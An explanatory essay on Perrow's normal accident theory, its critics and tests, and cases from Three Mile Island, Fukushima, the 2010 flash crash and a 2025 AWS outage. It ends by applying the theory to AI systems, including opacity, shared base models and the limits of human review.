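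The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued for removing the danger with the phrase "what you don't have, can't leak". A factory that makes a poisonous chemical only as it needs it has no large tank to burst. Designers can also make some mistakes physically impossible. On anaesthetic machines, for instance, the pins on the oxygen connection don't match the holes on a cylinder of another gas. The pins work just as well when a nurse is tired, and they add no alarm that someone could misread.

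Perrow considered more than redundancy. He wrote that most systems that started out complex and tightly coupled had become less so, and he later wanted smaller stores of dangerous materials. The main disagreement is about how often designers can make such changes at a price people will accept. Dulac and colleagues write that simpler, looser designs "can usually achieve the same basic goals". Leveson and colleagues are less confident, saying such designs are often less efficient and may not do the job acceptably. If Leveson and colleagues are right, Perrow's economic explanation for why dangerous designs survive remains plausible.

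### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative starts with the conditions that must hold for a system to be safe, which she calls *safety constraints*. For example, two aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. An accident happens when the people, machines and rules that should enforce a constraint fail to do so. This can happen because something broke, or because a controller acted on a *process model*, Leveson's term for the controller's picture of the system, that was wrong. The lander's process model was wrong about whether it had reached the ground, and the operators at Three Mile Island were wrong about how much water was in the reactor.

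The approach applies to governments too. In 2000, contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, made about 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had closed its water-testing laboratory, and nobody required the private laboratories that replaced it to report bacteria to the ministries responsible. Without those reports, officials could believe that the water was safe.

Leveson used these ideas to develop a method of hazard analysis called STPA. A walk-in cabinet of high-voltage equipment can illustrate its steps. A sensor on the door signals to a controller whether the door is open, and the controller switches the power off when the door opens and on when it closes.

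The analyst first names the loss to prevent, which is someone getting an electric shock, and the hazard that could lead to it, which is that someone can touch live equipment. A constraint follows from this: the power must never be on while the door is open. The analyst then draws the control loop, from the door to the sensor, the controller and the switch, and asks how each command could be unsafe:

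| | Command to switch off | Command to switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The door opens and the equipment stays live | No danger |
| Given when it shouldn't be | No danger | The equipment goes live with the door open |
| Given at the wrong time | Someone reaches in before the power goes off | The power returns before the door is fully shut |

STPA also asks whether a command could stop too soon or go on too long, but that doesn't matter for a simple switch.

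Finally, the analyst asks how each unsafe case could happen. A jammed sensor could keep the power on, which an ordinary analysis of failures would also find. But a worker might also tape the sensor down to test the equipment with the door open, or the equipment might store enough charge to kill someone after the power goes off. The door might also swing shut behind a worker, and the controller would restore the power because it was designed as if a closed door meant an empty cabinet. Every part would have worked and the constraint about the door would still hold, so the analyst has to add a constraint that the power must stay off while anyone is inside.

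The analysis suggests fixes other than a second sensor. The door can break the circuit directly, so the power no longer depends on a sensor being right. A resistor can drain the stored charge. Each worker can carry in a key that must be back in its slot outside before the power will come on.

Starting from the hazard helps because a system usually has far fewer hazards than combinations of failures. The method gives people better prompts, but somebody still has to think of the stored charge and the worker inside, so it doesn't solve the completeness problem.

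Leveson and colleagues list projects that have used their approach, from missile defence to outpatient surgery. In one analysis for NASA, they calculated that trying to speed up development of a new spacecraft would make the design much less safe and, because of the extra rework, would shorten the schedule by less than 2 per cent. These examples show that people can use the approach on large projects and get surprising advice from it, but not that the projects had fewer accidents as a result.

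### Lifeboats for any kind of sinking

Dulac and colleagues also point out that people can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of a sinking. A ship may hit ice, a rock, a mine or another ship, but in most of these accidents people end up needing to get off. One precaution can therefore cover causes that nobody has thought of. The *Britannic* carried enough lifeboats because the *Titanic* had hit an iceberg, and those boats saved people when the *Britannic* hit a mine.

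Suppose an accident at a chemical plant has a yearly chance *p* and would kill 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000*p* a year. If the owners cut the amount of chemical to a tenth and deaths fall in proportion, the expected number falls to 100*p*. The improvement is tenfold whatever *p* is, so it holds even if the analysts have missed half the possible causes.

But lifeboats do depend on how a ship sinks, because launching them takes time and a ship that stays fairly upright. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized too fast for anyone to launch its boats, and more people would probably have died if it had not come to rest on a sandbank with one side above the water. The event that makes a protection necessary can also impair it. At Fukushima, the flood that cut off the power for cooling the reactors also made it much harder to release the pressure building up in the containment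 vessels.

People can limit the consequences of an accident without foreseeing every cause, but they still need to know roughly how large it could be. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it was about 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute very little. The Navy had used the expected size to decide how large an area to keep clear of ships, and radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat outside that area. One of the boat's crew died later that year.

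### When the first accident is too large

The amount of poison in a tank limits the harm it can do, but there is no such limit for something that spreads by itself. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared in the 1950s reappeared and spread around the world. It was so similar to the old strain that many scientists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If they are right, storing less of the virus would have made little difference, because a single infection could have been enough to start the outbreak.

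Nuclear war is the extreme case. Shelters and hospitals could save some people, but nobody could keep the harm small or count on learning from the first war. That leaves only *p* to reduce in the calculation above, and people estimate *p* badly when they miss some of the causes. Perrow's question of whether to have a technology at all is hardest to avoid for technologies that can cause harm on this scale.

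Engineers can still sometimes prevent such an accident without predicting what would set it off. From the late 1970s, new American nuclear bombs had a *strong link*, which keeps stray electricity away from the detonators, and a *weak link*, a part the bomb needs in order to explode. In a fire, the weak link is meant to fail first, so that the bomb is already disabled when the strong link fails. The designers don't need to know whether a fuel leak or a foam cushion will start the fire. But these parts protect only against a bomb going off by accident, not against someone launching the weapons on purpose because of a false warning.

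## How has the theory fared when tested and in other industries?

Testing Perrow's theory directly would mean rating many systems for complexity and coupling, then checking whether the ones with high ratings had more system accidents. Very few researchers have tried, mainly because they don't agree on how to rate the systems.

### A chart without a scale

Perrow listed the signs of complexity and tight coupling but gave no rule for combining them. If one plant has many feedback loops and another has many shared connections, his list gives no way to decide which is more complex. Sammarco (2003), in *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems*, quotes an early critic, Robert Kates, who thought that without clear criteria Perrow's examples seemed "anecdotal, inconsistent, and subjective".

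Without a scale, people can also classify a system after they know its accident record. Suppose a chemical plant runs for 40 years without a serious accident. A defender of the theory can say that the plant hasn't run for long enough or must be less tightly coupled than it looked. If the plant explodes the next year, the defender can count the explosion as support for the theory. A theory that fits every possible result is *unfalsifiable*, and its successes mean little. Perrow saw this danger, and wrote in a footnote quoted by Leveson and colleagues that a test of his scheme would need systems he had not examined and "more rigorous concepts".

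Leveson and colleagues compared his chart with accident rates and found that the two did not match. Perrow rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet there has never been an accidental nuclear explosion, and commercial flying is remarkably safe. Mining is lower on his chart but has always been dangerous. (They also count chemical plants as a dangerous kind of manufacturing, which Perrow rated low, but he had placed chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems.)

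The comparison isn't quite fair to Perrow, who was predicting system accidents, not accidents in general. Most roof falls in mines are probably component failure accidents, so even thousands of them would not contradict him. But this defence brings back the original problem, because someone has to decide which accidents were system accidents.

Leveson and colleagues make a more persuasive argument about hazards. Perrow thought processes that transform materials were especially risky, and he said bakeries were safe because their interactions were linear. They reply that a bakery could have very complex interactions and still be safe, because it contains nothing that could do much harm. A fair test would therefore compare systems that can have the same kind of accident. It would also rate each design separately, since two plants in the same industry can differ a great deal.

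### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, of the Australian National University, has taken the criticism furthest. He argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its terms are too vague to show which ones, and that it has little relevance to policy. He challenged Perrow's best example in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), arguing that management failures, particularly failures to communicate information, readily explain the accident. He thinks Perrow wanted to shift the blame away from the operators, and says his own explanation does this equally well. In *Issues in safety science* (2014), he wrote that normal accident theory "fails to explain any real accident".

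Plenty of evidence supports him. Water had leaked into the air lines at least twice before the accident, the relief valve or one near it had been leaking for weeks, and Babcock & Wilcox had not acted on a warning its own engineers had proposed.

One answer is Downer's argument that nobody can tell dangerous faults from harmless ones beforehand. It applies better to the leaking valve than to the proposed warning, because the engineers who wrote the warning had already identified the danger.

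The management explanation is also hard to falsify, because investigators can find an ignored memo or an overdue repair in almost any large organisation. A proper test would compare the plant with others that were just as badly managed but had no accident.

The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse comes close to such a comparison. The same valve fault led operators there to make the same decision about the pumps. Both plants lacked good guidance, but the Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, so its core gave off much less heat and the operators had more slack. They also found the valve sooner, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that management and coupling both mattered, and that Hopkins and Perrow may each have described part of the same accident.

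### What is left for the theory to explain?

In March 2000, *Technology Review* wrote of a new edition of Perrow's book that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* had borne out his warnings "perfectly". But Perrow counted none of them as system accidents. If he was right, his theory in its strict form explains Three Mile Island, a number of near misses and many small accidents, but few of the disasters that made people take it seriously.

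A looser version of the theory, which covers more accidents, holds that complexity and tight coupling make ordinary mistakes by managers and workers more harmful. Perrow came to see Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly this way. This version is also easier to test, because researchers don't have to decide which accidents were true system accidents. In *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Le Coze similarly finds Perrow's emphasis on technology too narrow, but thinks the book has a second, underlying message that may be more valuable.

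Hopkins objects that attempts to expand the theory by adding ideas about power and interest groups replace it with a different one. He seems right, at least, that if better management would have prevented an accident, it was not inevitable in Perrow's sense, however complex the plant was.

### Leaks and fires at oil refineries

Frederick Wolf made the best-known attempt to test the theory with numbers, first in a doctoral dissertation and then in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). According to Sammarco, the dissertation covered 36 refineries that operated from 1992 to 1997. Since they were all refineries, they could have broadly the same kinds of accident, unlike bakeries and chemical plants, which are hard to compare for that reason.

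To measure complexity, Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processes joined by pipes. At each *node*, a point where pipes and processes meet, operators monitor and control things such as flow, pressure and temperature. He counted the possible states of each of these and multiplied all the counts together:

C = Q₁ × Q₂ × Q₃ × … × Qₙ

Here n is the number of things monitored in the refinery, each Q is the number of states one of them can be in, and C is the largest number of states the refinery as a whole could be in. If flow, pressure and temperature can each be low, normal or high, one node has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states, and ten such nodes together have about 206 trillion.

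He measured coupling by the type of process. He rated continuous processes as tightly coupled, because they run in a fixed order with little slack, and batch and semi-continuous processes as looser, because workers have more freedom over timing and order. Refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material.

This is evidence for the looser version of the theory, but it has a serious weakness. If everything monitored has three possible states, C is 3ⁿ, so ranking refineries by C is the same as ranking them by how many things they monitor, which is mostly a measure of size. A larger refinery has more pipes that can leak, and would have more releases even if every release were a component failure accident. A test would have to compare refineries of similar size to provide much evidence about hidden interactions.

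Sammarco similarly criticizes another researcher, Joseph Sharit, for judging a system's complexity by counting its complex features. Sammarco compares this to judging software by counting its lines of code. He also points out that Wolf's index applies only to refineries, and that the study covers only the accidents refineries typically have.

In a follow-up, *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied a sample of 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01) between the resources available to a refinery and its record of accidental releases. He suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process itself. This is plausible, since spare staff and spare time cost money. But it also brings Wolf closer to Hopkins, because removing slack to save money is a management decision. The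 p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a relationship that strong. It doesn't show that lack of money caused the releases, since poorer refineries may also be older.

Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), tested an earlier step in Perrow's argument, that people find complex systems harder to understand. He had 32 people carry out tasks on both a simpler and a more complex version of a computer-simulated lighting system, then rate how predictable the system was, how well they could see what it was doing, and how easy it was to use.

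He measured complexity from a diagram of the system's requirements, in which arrows show what depends on what. One of his 15 measures was the number of independent paths through the diagram:

number of paths = arrows − boxes + 2

Four boxes joined in a row by three arrows have one path, while the same boxes joined by seven arrows have five. Five of the 15 measures correlated with people's ratings, and people rated the more complex versions worse on all three criteria.

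An engineer can calculate these measures before anyone builds the system, so nobody can adjust them later to fit its accident record. But the experiment measured people's opinions of a lighting system, so it is only weak evidence about accidents such as refinery fires.

### Fukushima

The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011 flooded the site to about 15 metres above sea level. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for about 6 metres. In 2008 a calculation for the company had produced a possible height of 15.7 metres, based on a 2002 government assessment that a great earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, off the east coast. TEPCO's managers doubted the assessment and asked a civil engineering society to study the question before they built anything. They gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure four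 days before the tsunami.

The investigation commission set up by Japan's parliament (2012) called the accident "profoundly manmade" and said that people could and should have foreseen it. But in March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives, whose defence was that the 2002 assessment was too unreliable to act on. Even if their doubts were reasonable, they knew about the scenario and left it out, so it was discounted rather than unimagined.

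The flood was also a common-cause failure. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators kept supplying power. Some of the others stayed dry, but seawater ruined the electrical panels that distributed their power. Reactor engineers had known for decades that a plant without power would lose its cooling and its fuel would then melt. In Perrow's terms, this makes Fukushima mainly a component failure accident. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres, but it shut down safely, largely because its builders had put it almost 15 metres above the sea.

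Some of what happened inside the plant looks more like a normal accident. Unit 1 had an emergency cooling system, the isolation condenser, that could run without pumps and needed hardly any power. Its designers made the valves close automatically if their control circuit lost power, to seal the pipes in case one had broken, so the power failure shut the system off. For hours, managers thought it was still working. A gauge also wrongly showed enough water over the fuel. Four days after the tsunami, the Unit 4 building exploded, although its reactor had no fuel in it. Hydrogen from Unit 3 had flowed in through exhaust pipes the two units shared.

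These hidden connections made the accident worse and harder to manage. But none of them would have mattered if the electrical equipment had stayed dry, so Perrow's later view of Fukushima as a management failure fits the evidence well.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, explained the events in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

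At 2.32 p.m., when investors were already nervous about Greek debt, a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts whose price follows a broad index of American shares. The computer program that placed the orders was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

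High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began trading them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though there were few new buyers. For example, if trading rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program's target would rise from 900 to 2,700.

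At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to rise.

The trouble had already spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had set their computers to pause trading when prices moved strangely. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some sell orders then went through at *stub quotes*, absurd prices such as one cent that firms posted only because the rules required them to quote something. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from what the shares had been worth moments before.

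The crash met both of Perrow's conditions. The selling program and the traders' computers formed an unplanned feedback loop, and the whole collapse took minutes. The five-second stop provided very little slack, but it seems to have been enough to stop the collapse. It is less clear whether anything failed. The program followed its users' instructions, much as the Mars Polar Lander's software did. If a careless instruction counts as a failure, as Perrow's DEPOSE list suggests, this was close to a pure system accident.

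But the cause is still disputed. The exchange that ran the futures market objected that the fund's orders made up less than 9 per cent of trading while they were being filled. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with helping to cause the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. If his deception did help cause the crash, the case fits Perrow's theory less well than one in which small failures combined without anyone intending harm.

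Regulators responded with automatic trading halts for individual shares. This safeguard created new interactions, as Perrow would have expected. On 24 August 2015 there were almost 1,300 halts, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares, and they made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

In *The Meltdown Was Not an Accident* (2010), Perrow agreed that finance was complex and tightly coupled, but he did not apply his theory to the 2008 financial crisis. He blamed the crisis on powerful people who had ignored warnings and served their own interests.

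### The Amazon cloud outage

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, began disrupting apps and websites around the world. The company published its own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*. DynamoDB is a database that many customers and many of Amazon's other services depend on.

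Computers find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the *domain name system* (DNS), the internet's address book. Amazon updates the addresses automatically. One program, the Planner, writes lists of the addresses to use, and programs called Enactors put the lists into effect. For safety, Amazon ran three independent Enactors in different locations.

That night the protection failed in the following steps:

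1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then fell far behind schedule.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer lists, and a second Enactor put one of them into effect.
3. The slow Enactor finally applied its old list over the new one. Its check was by now out of date.
4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up that deleted very old lists, including the one that had just come into use.

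This left DynamoDB's main address in the region with no entries and the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. They found the source of the problem in about 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2.25 a.m.

But the outage continued. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers relies on DynamoDB to renew a kind of lease on each one, and many leases had expired while the database was down. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out before they finished and joined the queue again. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and the engineers proceeded cautiously to avoid making things worse. Later, automatic health checks began to remove working equipment from service because new servers had not yet received their network settings. The engineers switched off part of that safeguard at 9.36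 a.m. Amazon's main computing service recovered fully at 1.50 p.m., 14 hours after the first errors.

Of the three cases, this one fits Perrow's definition best. A delay, an outdated check and a clean-up were each harmless in normal conditions, but together they caused a failure that none of the designers had anticipated. Redundancy was part of the cause, because the failure required one Enactor to overtake another. The database and the servers were also tightly coupled, and the recovery led to more unexpected problems.

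There is still a case for calling the outage a component failure accident. Programmers have known for decades about *race conditions*, faults in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first, and Amazon described a hidden defect in one system. A better check when the addresses were written would have prevented this outage. Amazon's account is also the main evidence, and the company has some reason to prefer an unlucky coincidence to bad design as the explanation. For customers, though, the outage was a discounted scenario. The same region had suffered major outages before, and companies that relied on it alone had usually decided that a backup elsewhere would cost too much.

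### Military software

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers look for causes too late. His study *Machine Failing* (2024), published in the Texas National Security Review, examines how the American military buys software. The military has mostly used the *waterfall* method, in which contractors fix the requirements first, then design, build and test in that order. The people who will use the software may not try it until the end, when changes are expensive.

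His first example is from the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and 28 American soldiers died. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but it could not store a tenth exactly and lost about 0.000000095 seconds at each count. After running continuously for 100 hours, it had counted 3.6 million tenths and fallen about 0.34 seconds behind. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system searched for the missile in the wrong place. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

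Ding says this accident came from a scenario that the contractors had discounted because they knew too little about how soldiers used the system. In Ding's view, it was not a normal accident, since people understood the cause, and a better army culture would not have prevented it.

His main cases include three sets of accidents:

- In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display gave the height but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads. An engineer at the contractor, Matt Jaffe, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s.
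- In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, and locked on to another American aircraft, whose pilot destroyed the battery. Training exercises had already shown that the Patriot was poor at telling friends from enemies.
- In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had become confused about which station controlled the steering and the propellers. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on human factors when it modernised the controls.

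Ding grants that parts of these accidents fit Perrow's theory. On the *Vincennes*, the computer may have changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have learned, correctly, that an aircraft was descending. In Iraq, Patriot radars close to one another could produce false missile tracks, which helps explain the loss of the American aircraft there. But he thinks an alert could have told the *Vincennes* crew about the new number, and that most of the other problems were predictable.

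The theories conflict less than this suggests. Perrow included design among his causes of failure, and Ding agrees that bad procurement can make a system complex and tightly coupled. Ding's account is also close to Turner's, because the people with the important information did not make the decisions.

He chose three sets of accidents involving software built by the waterfall method, but the military built most of its software that way, including systems that never had a serious accident. To show that the method causes accidents, he would need to compare the accident rates of systems built by different methods.

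Ding's fourth case, the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, comes nearest. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, had developed a flight-planning tool in small steps with constant advice from its users. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that a failure there would have had different consequences from a mistaken missile launch. He also doubts that continuous updates are appropriate for nuclear command systems, where users can't safely discover a fault by running into it.

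## Does the theory fit AI systems?

The software in Ding's cases mostly followed rules that programmers had written. Most current AI systems are instead neural networks, programs containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers *train* a network by changing these numbers until its outputs match examples or earn a high score. Nobody writes the rules the network follows, so nobody can read them to predict what it will do in a new situation. Several researchers have applied Perrow's theory to such systems, but they disagree about how much of it fits. Trained systems may also be dangerous in a way that has little to do with his theory.

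### From weapons to language models

The early work was about weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, compared weapons that would choose and attack targets on their own with weapons that need a person's approval for each attack, leaving aside law and ethics. He adopted Perrow's claim that testing and training can make accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems rarer but can't eliminate them.

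Scharre added that the damage an accident could do depends on how hazardous the task is and on how long the system runs between going wrong and someone correcting it. If a weapon waits for approval, a person can stop it before it attacks the wrong target. An unsupervised weapon could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, and every other weapon with the same flaw might do the same.

Two papers from 2018 took opposite sides in the old argument between Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. Matthijs Maas, then a legal researcher in Copenhagen, sided with Perrow in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018). He argued that new AI systems met all of Perrow's criteria and that many could be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear plants. He added that people may not recognise a near miss when they can't see how a system reaches its decisions. He also thought competition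 would increase the risk, especially in war, where opposing automated systems could escalate a conflict before anyone stepped in.

Maas allows for exceptions, such as a program that advises on prison sentences. It may be biased, but courts and prisons act on its advice slowly, which leaves time to notice errors. Some of his supporting cases are weaker than they look. He cites the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 as an application of Perrow's theory, but *Machine Failing* treats most of those problems as predictable. He also lists the *Challenger* disaster, which Perrow did not consider a system accident.

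In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that people and AI should work together as a high-reliability organisation, and that nobody should use AI for high-risk work where that is impossible. At 15 public events, face recognition helped the South Wales Police catch 234 wanted people, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms were wrong. Staff with enough time could check each alarm, but an officer using face recognition in a body camera could not do so while facing someone who might be armed.

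Dietterich also proposed that AI systems watch their human colleagues for overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt operations. Perrow would probably have objected, because a monitor that can stop everything is another part that can misjudge a situation.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) combines both theories with research on AI safety. It reconciles them using an idea from Shrivastava and colleagues, who thought the two theories described different periods in an organisation's life. In their view, a careful organisation can prevent accidents for years while its people gradually stop following written procedures. When an emergency then requires close coordination that they no longer practise, a normal accident follows.

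In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers encountered a fault called *bursting* in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they learn how a machine responds. While the machine runs steadily, its behaviour gives the controller little to learn from, so the settings can drift until the machine suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides the missing information, and the controller recovers. A long steady period can therefore make such a system less safe while it appears to be working perfectly.

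Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Viewpoint*, added two properties to Perrow's complexity and coupling. The first is availability, because almost anyone can download an AI model, whereas few people can build a nuclear plant. The second is incompleteness, because people deploy AI systems that work only some of the time. They were more cautious than Maas about coupling. They thought AI models were already complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems passed one model's output to another.

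That was reasonable in January 2023, but developers now often connect models to tools and to other models. Most of the failures Bianchi and colleagues mention aren't system accidents, though. For example, a program translated "good morning" as "attack them" and got an innocent man into trouble with the police. One component had failed, and apparently nobody checked its output before acting on it.

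### Drift inside AI companies

Two papers from 2026 put more of the blame on organisations. One uses the American sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually accept warning signs as ordinary because no disaster has followed. Vaughan developed it in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, argued that the seals might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight.

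Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way, and describe four causes:

- Pressure to release products makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who urge caution have to prove that a release is dangerous.
- Each release without a disaster makes the next one seem safer.
- Safety researchers and the managers who decide on releases work in different parts of the company, so warnings don't always reach the people who need them.
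- The companies write and enforce many of their own safety rules.

They compare the last of these with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019 after faulty sensor data caused its software to push the nose down. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf.

None of this requires anyone to behave badly. According to Barkett and colleagues, a company can complete every step of its safety process and still drift, because people reinterpret the results of each step. They call their account of Three Mile Island complementary to Perrow's, but they think people can interrupt the drift, so the accidents it leads to are not inevitable in his sense.

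Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them well. They acknowledge that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. Their evidence about AI companies includes published policies, testing practices and the public departures of safety researchers. People who resign in protest may know a great deal, but they are also the employees most likely to think the company careless. Internal records would be a better test, since they could show whether a company had relaxed its standards after each uneventful release.

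Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) depart further from Perrow in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (The title plays on *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, and AUC is a common measure of how well a program classifies things.) They argue that disasters such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl came from hazards that people knew about and did not act on, rather than from unforeseeable interactions.

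One AI example does not fit the theory well. An American healthcare program used past spending on patients to judge how ill they were and choose who got extra care. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The developers were already worried about bias but failed to imagine this problem. Asking what past spending actually measured would have revealed it.

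Kroll and colleagues keep Perrow's idea that parts that are safe individually can be dangerous together. They therefore object when companies treat a model's score on a safety test as evidence that the whole system is safe. The score measures one component, but harm also depends on what the model can control, who uses it, and what they do when it is wrong.

### Five features, and the evidence for them

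These works point to five features of AI systems that correspond to something in Perrow's theory. The support for them varies:

| Feature of AI systems | Counterpart in the theory | Support in these works |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | Interactions that operators can't see | Measured in single models |
| Agents that act on one another's output | Feedback loops | Mostly asserted, with a few cases |
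| Shared base models | Common-cause failure | Asserted |
| Machine speed | Tight coupling | Asserted in general, though easy to measure |
| Human review | Slack | Measured in a few settings |

There is good evidence that models are opaque. Williams and Yampolskiy cite experiments in which changing a single pixel made a program misidentify an image. Ilyas and colleagues explained such errors by showing that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that people can't see. These patterns do help identify the object, so a classifier can be right for reasons that nobody looking at the picture could check.

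But the experiments tested models on their own, so they don't show that opacity makes system accidents more common. Counting parts doesn't help much either. Maas cites estimates that software contains 15 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines, but a neural network's behaviour depends mainly on its parameters, not on lines of code. Bianchi and colleagues mention that the language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, but that number measures size and has the same weakness as Wolf's index of refineries.

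Some researchers try to make models less opaque by having them explain their behaviour. In one experiment, a simulated household robot described its own failures in plain language with about 90 per cent accuracy, and its wrong descriptions were close to the right ones. Williams and Yampolskiy think explanations are useful, but warn that a wrong explanation can do more harm than none, as the conflicting readings did at Three Mile Island.

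When AI agents act on one another's output, errors can build up. Suppose five models work in sequence, each is right 95 per cent of the time, and any error spoils the result. The chain is then right about 77 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 5). In Perrow's terms this is still a linear interaction, because anyone who checks each step can find where the error came in.

Loops are harder to understand. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed an incident in which Wikipedia editing bots kept undoing each other's changes, even though each bot was doing what its maker wanted. The flash crash of 2010 was a more damaging loop, but the programs involved were mostly simple trading rules, so it is stronger evidence about automated systems in general than about AI.

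Combining several steps into a single model removes some of these connections but can also hide them. Bianchi and colleagues point out that older translation programs worked in separate stages, and engineers could check the result of each. A neural network does the whole job at once, so engineers have no intermediate results to check.

The third feature is that many products depend on the same few base models, so a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it. This matters most when a company uses one AI system to check another. Like the two pumps that shared a power supply, AI reviewers built on the same base model could fail together far more often than independent ones would.

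Researchers have to measure how much of the error real systems share, and the answer will differ between systems. Computer scientists have known since 2013 that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others that engineers trained separately. Dietterich recommended using varied models together so that no single model's error would be critical, but the image experiments suggest that separate training alone may not make them varied enough.

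Machine speed matters because a faster system can do more damage in the time Scharre describes, before someone corrects a failure. Suppose people take ten minutes to notice that a payment system has gone wrong and switch it off. They would have ten wrong payments to sort out if it makes one a minute, but 60,000 if it makes 100 a second. Engineers can easily measure a program's speed, but people's reaction time is harder to predict because it depends on whether they recognise the problem.

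Human review is supposed to provide slack. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a car controlled through a language model should show a confirmation screen before it carries out a command. This would work well for a change of destination but not for emergency braking, because a car at 60 miles an hour travels 264 feet in the three seconds it might take someone to read the screen and respond.

People also pay less attention when a machine does most of the work. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona failed to recognise a woman wheeling a bicycle across the road, and killed her. The safety driver was supposed to take over if the car made a mistake, but in-car video showed lapses in the driver's attention. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues use the case to argue that people make poor backups for automation, and that companies sometimes keep a "human in the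 loop" mainly to take the blame. So a company can't show that it has slack just by saying that a person reviews the decisions. It would have to test how many bad decisions the reviewer catches at the speed and volume of real work.

### A part that searches

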